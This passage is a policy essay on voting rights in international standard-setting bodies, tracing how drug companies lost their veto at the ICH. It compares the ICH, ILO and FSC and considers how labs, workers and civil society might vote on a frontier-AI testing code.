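### Why drug companies lost their veto

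The companies had helped to create the ICH. The European drug industry's federation hosted its founding meeting in Brussels in April 1990, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Has a Regulatory Putsch Been Overlooked in the Distractions of Summer?*. Companies had to repeat slow and expensive tests to sell the same medicine in different markets, so they wanted common requirements. Three regulators and three industry associations, from Europe, Japan and the United States, worked by consensus, so the associations could stop the regulators from starting work on a subject.

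In June 2012 the parties met in Fukuoka, Japan, and agreed to change this. If the six could not agree to take up a new topic, the three regulators could do so without the companies. Regulators would also chair the expert groups. Companies would still help collect the technical evidence, but regulators would turn it into a guideline, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *ICH move corrects regulator* (2012) reports. Industry's clearest loss was thus its power to keep a topic off the agenda. The ICH said it would continue to work by consensus.

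*Revised ICH process* (2012), a news item from the consultancy NSF Health Sciences, attributes the reform to pressure from the European Commission after the Mediator affair. Mediator, a French diabetes drug widely prescribed for weight loss, was on sale for more than 30 years before the authorities withdrew it in 2009 because it could damage heart valves. The ICH gave a more general reason, that regulators have the ultimate responsibility for public health and may have different priorities from industry. It did not name any case in which the two had disagreed, and a columnist at Applied Clinical Trials who phoned in August to ask could not reach anyone.

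Critics had also called the ICH protectionist, because small manufacturers in poorer countries had to meet standards that large Western firms had influenced. Damien Bove, a regulatory consultant, told Outsourcing-Pharma that such criticisms were "probably valid". He added that the companies must have accepted the reform, since they helped pay for the ICH and had votes in it. They still had reasons to stay, because they kept their places in the expert groups and would benefit from common rules.

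Employers also vote at the ILO, but they cannot block a convention alone, and workers have as many votes as they do. At the ICH, drug companies could veto topics and shared decisions only with their regulators, while patients had no seat.

### Who still has no seat at the ICH

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) became a Swiss association in October 2015 and opened its membership to more regulators and industry groups. Its members vote only when they cannot reach consensus. Each member then has one vote, but industry members cannot vote on whether to adopt a final guideline (Lindström-Gommers, *ICH Reform*, 2016). By November 2025 the ICH had 25 members and 41 observers (RQA, *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers*, 2025).

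To gain a vote in the ICH, a new regulator must have attended at least three meetings in the previous two years, supplied experts and implemented at least three existing ICH guidelines. The ICH can reasonably want members that take its work seriously, but the last condition requires a regulator to adopt guidelines on which it had no vote. This is a problem for a regulator that wants to join because it dislikes those guidelines.

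Makers of generic medicines, which are cheaper copies of existing drugs, had a similar problem. The ICH wrote its guidelines for new, patented medicines, but regulators applied them to generics too. Berman argues in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* that this imposed unnecessary costs on generic manufacturers and so favoured the patent-holding companies, which had helped to write the guidelines. The 2015 reform gave generic manufacturers new rights but not equal status. The effect of giving "industry" a seat therefore depends heavily on which companies fill it.

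Patients have gained even less. The ICH's articles name them as the ultimate beneficiaries of its work, yet patient groups often do not even qualify as observers, according to Pink Sheet's *ICH Leadership Aims To Bring Patient Perspectives Into Global Guideline Development Process*. At a public meeting in October 2019, many participants wanted patients and clinicians to help develop guidelines directly. The management committee later agreed on the more modest steps of email alerts and more outreach.

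Taking away industry's vote does not end its influence. Berman distinguishes two forms of capture, in which regulators come to favour the companies they regulate. Regulators may depend on companies for information, or they may hear from far more companies than critics, and both can happen when companies have no vote. At the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, only states can be members, but industry observers vastly outnumber consumer groups.

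### What a vote requires

An organisation that gives non-governmental members a vote must decide in advance which groups get one, who casts it on their behalf and how much it counts. A public consultation can accept a comment from anyone without deciding whom that person represents.

| | ILO | FSC | ICH since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with votes | Governments, employers and workers | Economic, social and environmental interests, each split between North and South | Regulators and global industry associations |
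| Who chooses the voters | Governments, in agreement with the most representative employers' and workers' organisations | Members apply to join a chamber | The assembly admits members, which appoint their representatives |
| Weight | Two votes for each government, one for its employers and one for its workers | A third for each chamber, and half of that for each region | One vote for each member, but none for industry on final guidelines |

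Each definition leaves somebody out. The ILO has no natural place for self-employed people who are neither employers nor union members, and the ICH has none for patients. The FSC has the most flexible arrangement, because an organisation can apply to a chamber without winning an election or persuading a government. But its accountability is weaker, since an environmental charity in the FSC may answer only to its board, while a union delegate usually answers to an organisation whose members can replace its leaders.

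An organisation has to decide what its votes are for before it can decide how to weight them, so no weighting is neutral. The ILO gives workers and employers equal votes, although there are far more workers, on the reasonable view that each side needs protection from the other. Equal votes would make little sense if delegates were supposed to represent people in proportion to their numbers.

### Who would vote on frontier AI?

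Suppose governments want an international body to adopt the code on testing AI models, and they copy the ILO's structure. Each country would send four delegates: two from government, one from the labs and one from civil society. Every country has employers and workers, but few have a company that develops frontier models. Kenya could send someone from a bank that uses AI, but the bank may want stricter tests than the lab that sells it the model. The labs would then be heavily outvoted in the group meant to represent them. That might be good for safety, but the labs would have little reason to regard the vote as theirs.

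The FSC's model would let the labs form one chamber, with separate chambers for affected workers and for rights groups. The problem is its regional split, which would make the allocation of a sixth of the total vote depend on whether China was classified as northern or southern. Of the 20 companies known to have signed the Seoul commitments, three are Chinese. If those 20 formed the labs' chamber and only the Chinese companies counted as southern, each of the three would have 5.6 per cent of the total vote and each of the other 17 would have about 1 per cent. If China counted as northern, the southern half of the chamber would have no members.

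Civil society is harder to define. The groups that asked for an equal seat at the AI summits did not say what powers it should have, and thousands of organisations could claim it. Participants in the ICH's 2019 meeting suggested that organisations meeting published criteria could nominate candidates and elect an advisory panel. An AI body could use the same procedure but give the winners votes and limit their terms. The researcher could then stand for election, and other groups could remove her if they thought she cared only about languages. Well-funded charities would still find it easier to campaign, and the voters would be organisations rather than the people they claim to help.

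Workers who label training data would be easier to represent than most people whom AI affects, because they share an employer or platform and a set of complaints. Unions could nominate their delegates, provided freelancers could also vote. Chatbot users have much less in common. An AI body could fill their seats by lottery, as a citizens' assembly does, but then users could not hold the delegates to account.

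Separate seats make most sense where a rule puts a special burden on an identifiable group, as platform algorithms do on drivers. They are harder to justify for dangers that threaten everyone, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The affected group is then the whole population, which governments already claim to represent, although some of those claims are much better founded than others.

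Labs have the best-defined constituency and the strongest claim to expertise, so they would probably be the first to get votes. The ICH's experience suggests that they should not have a veto, especially over what the body may discuss. A lab that could keep a topic off the agenda could block a test for dangerous behaviour without having to argue against it.
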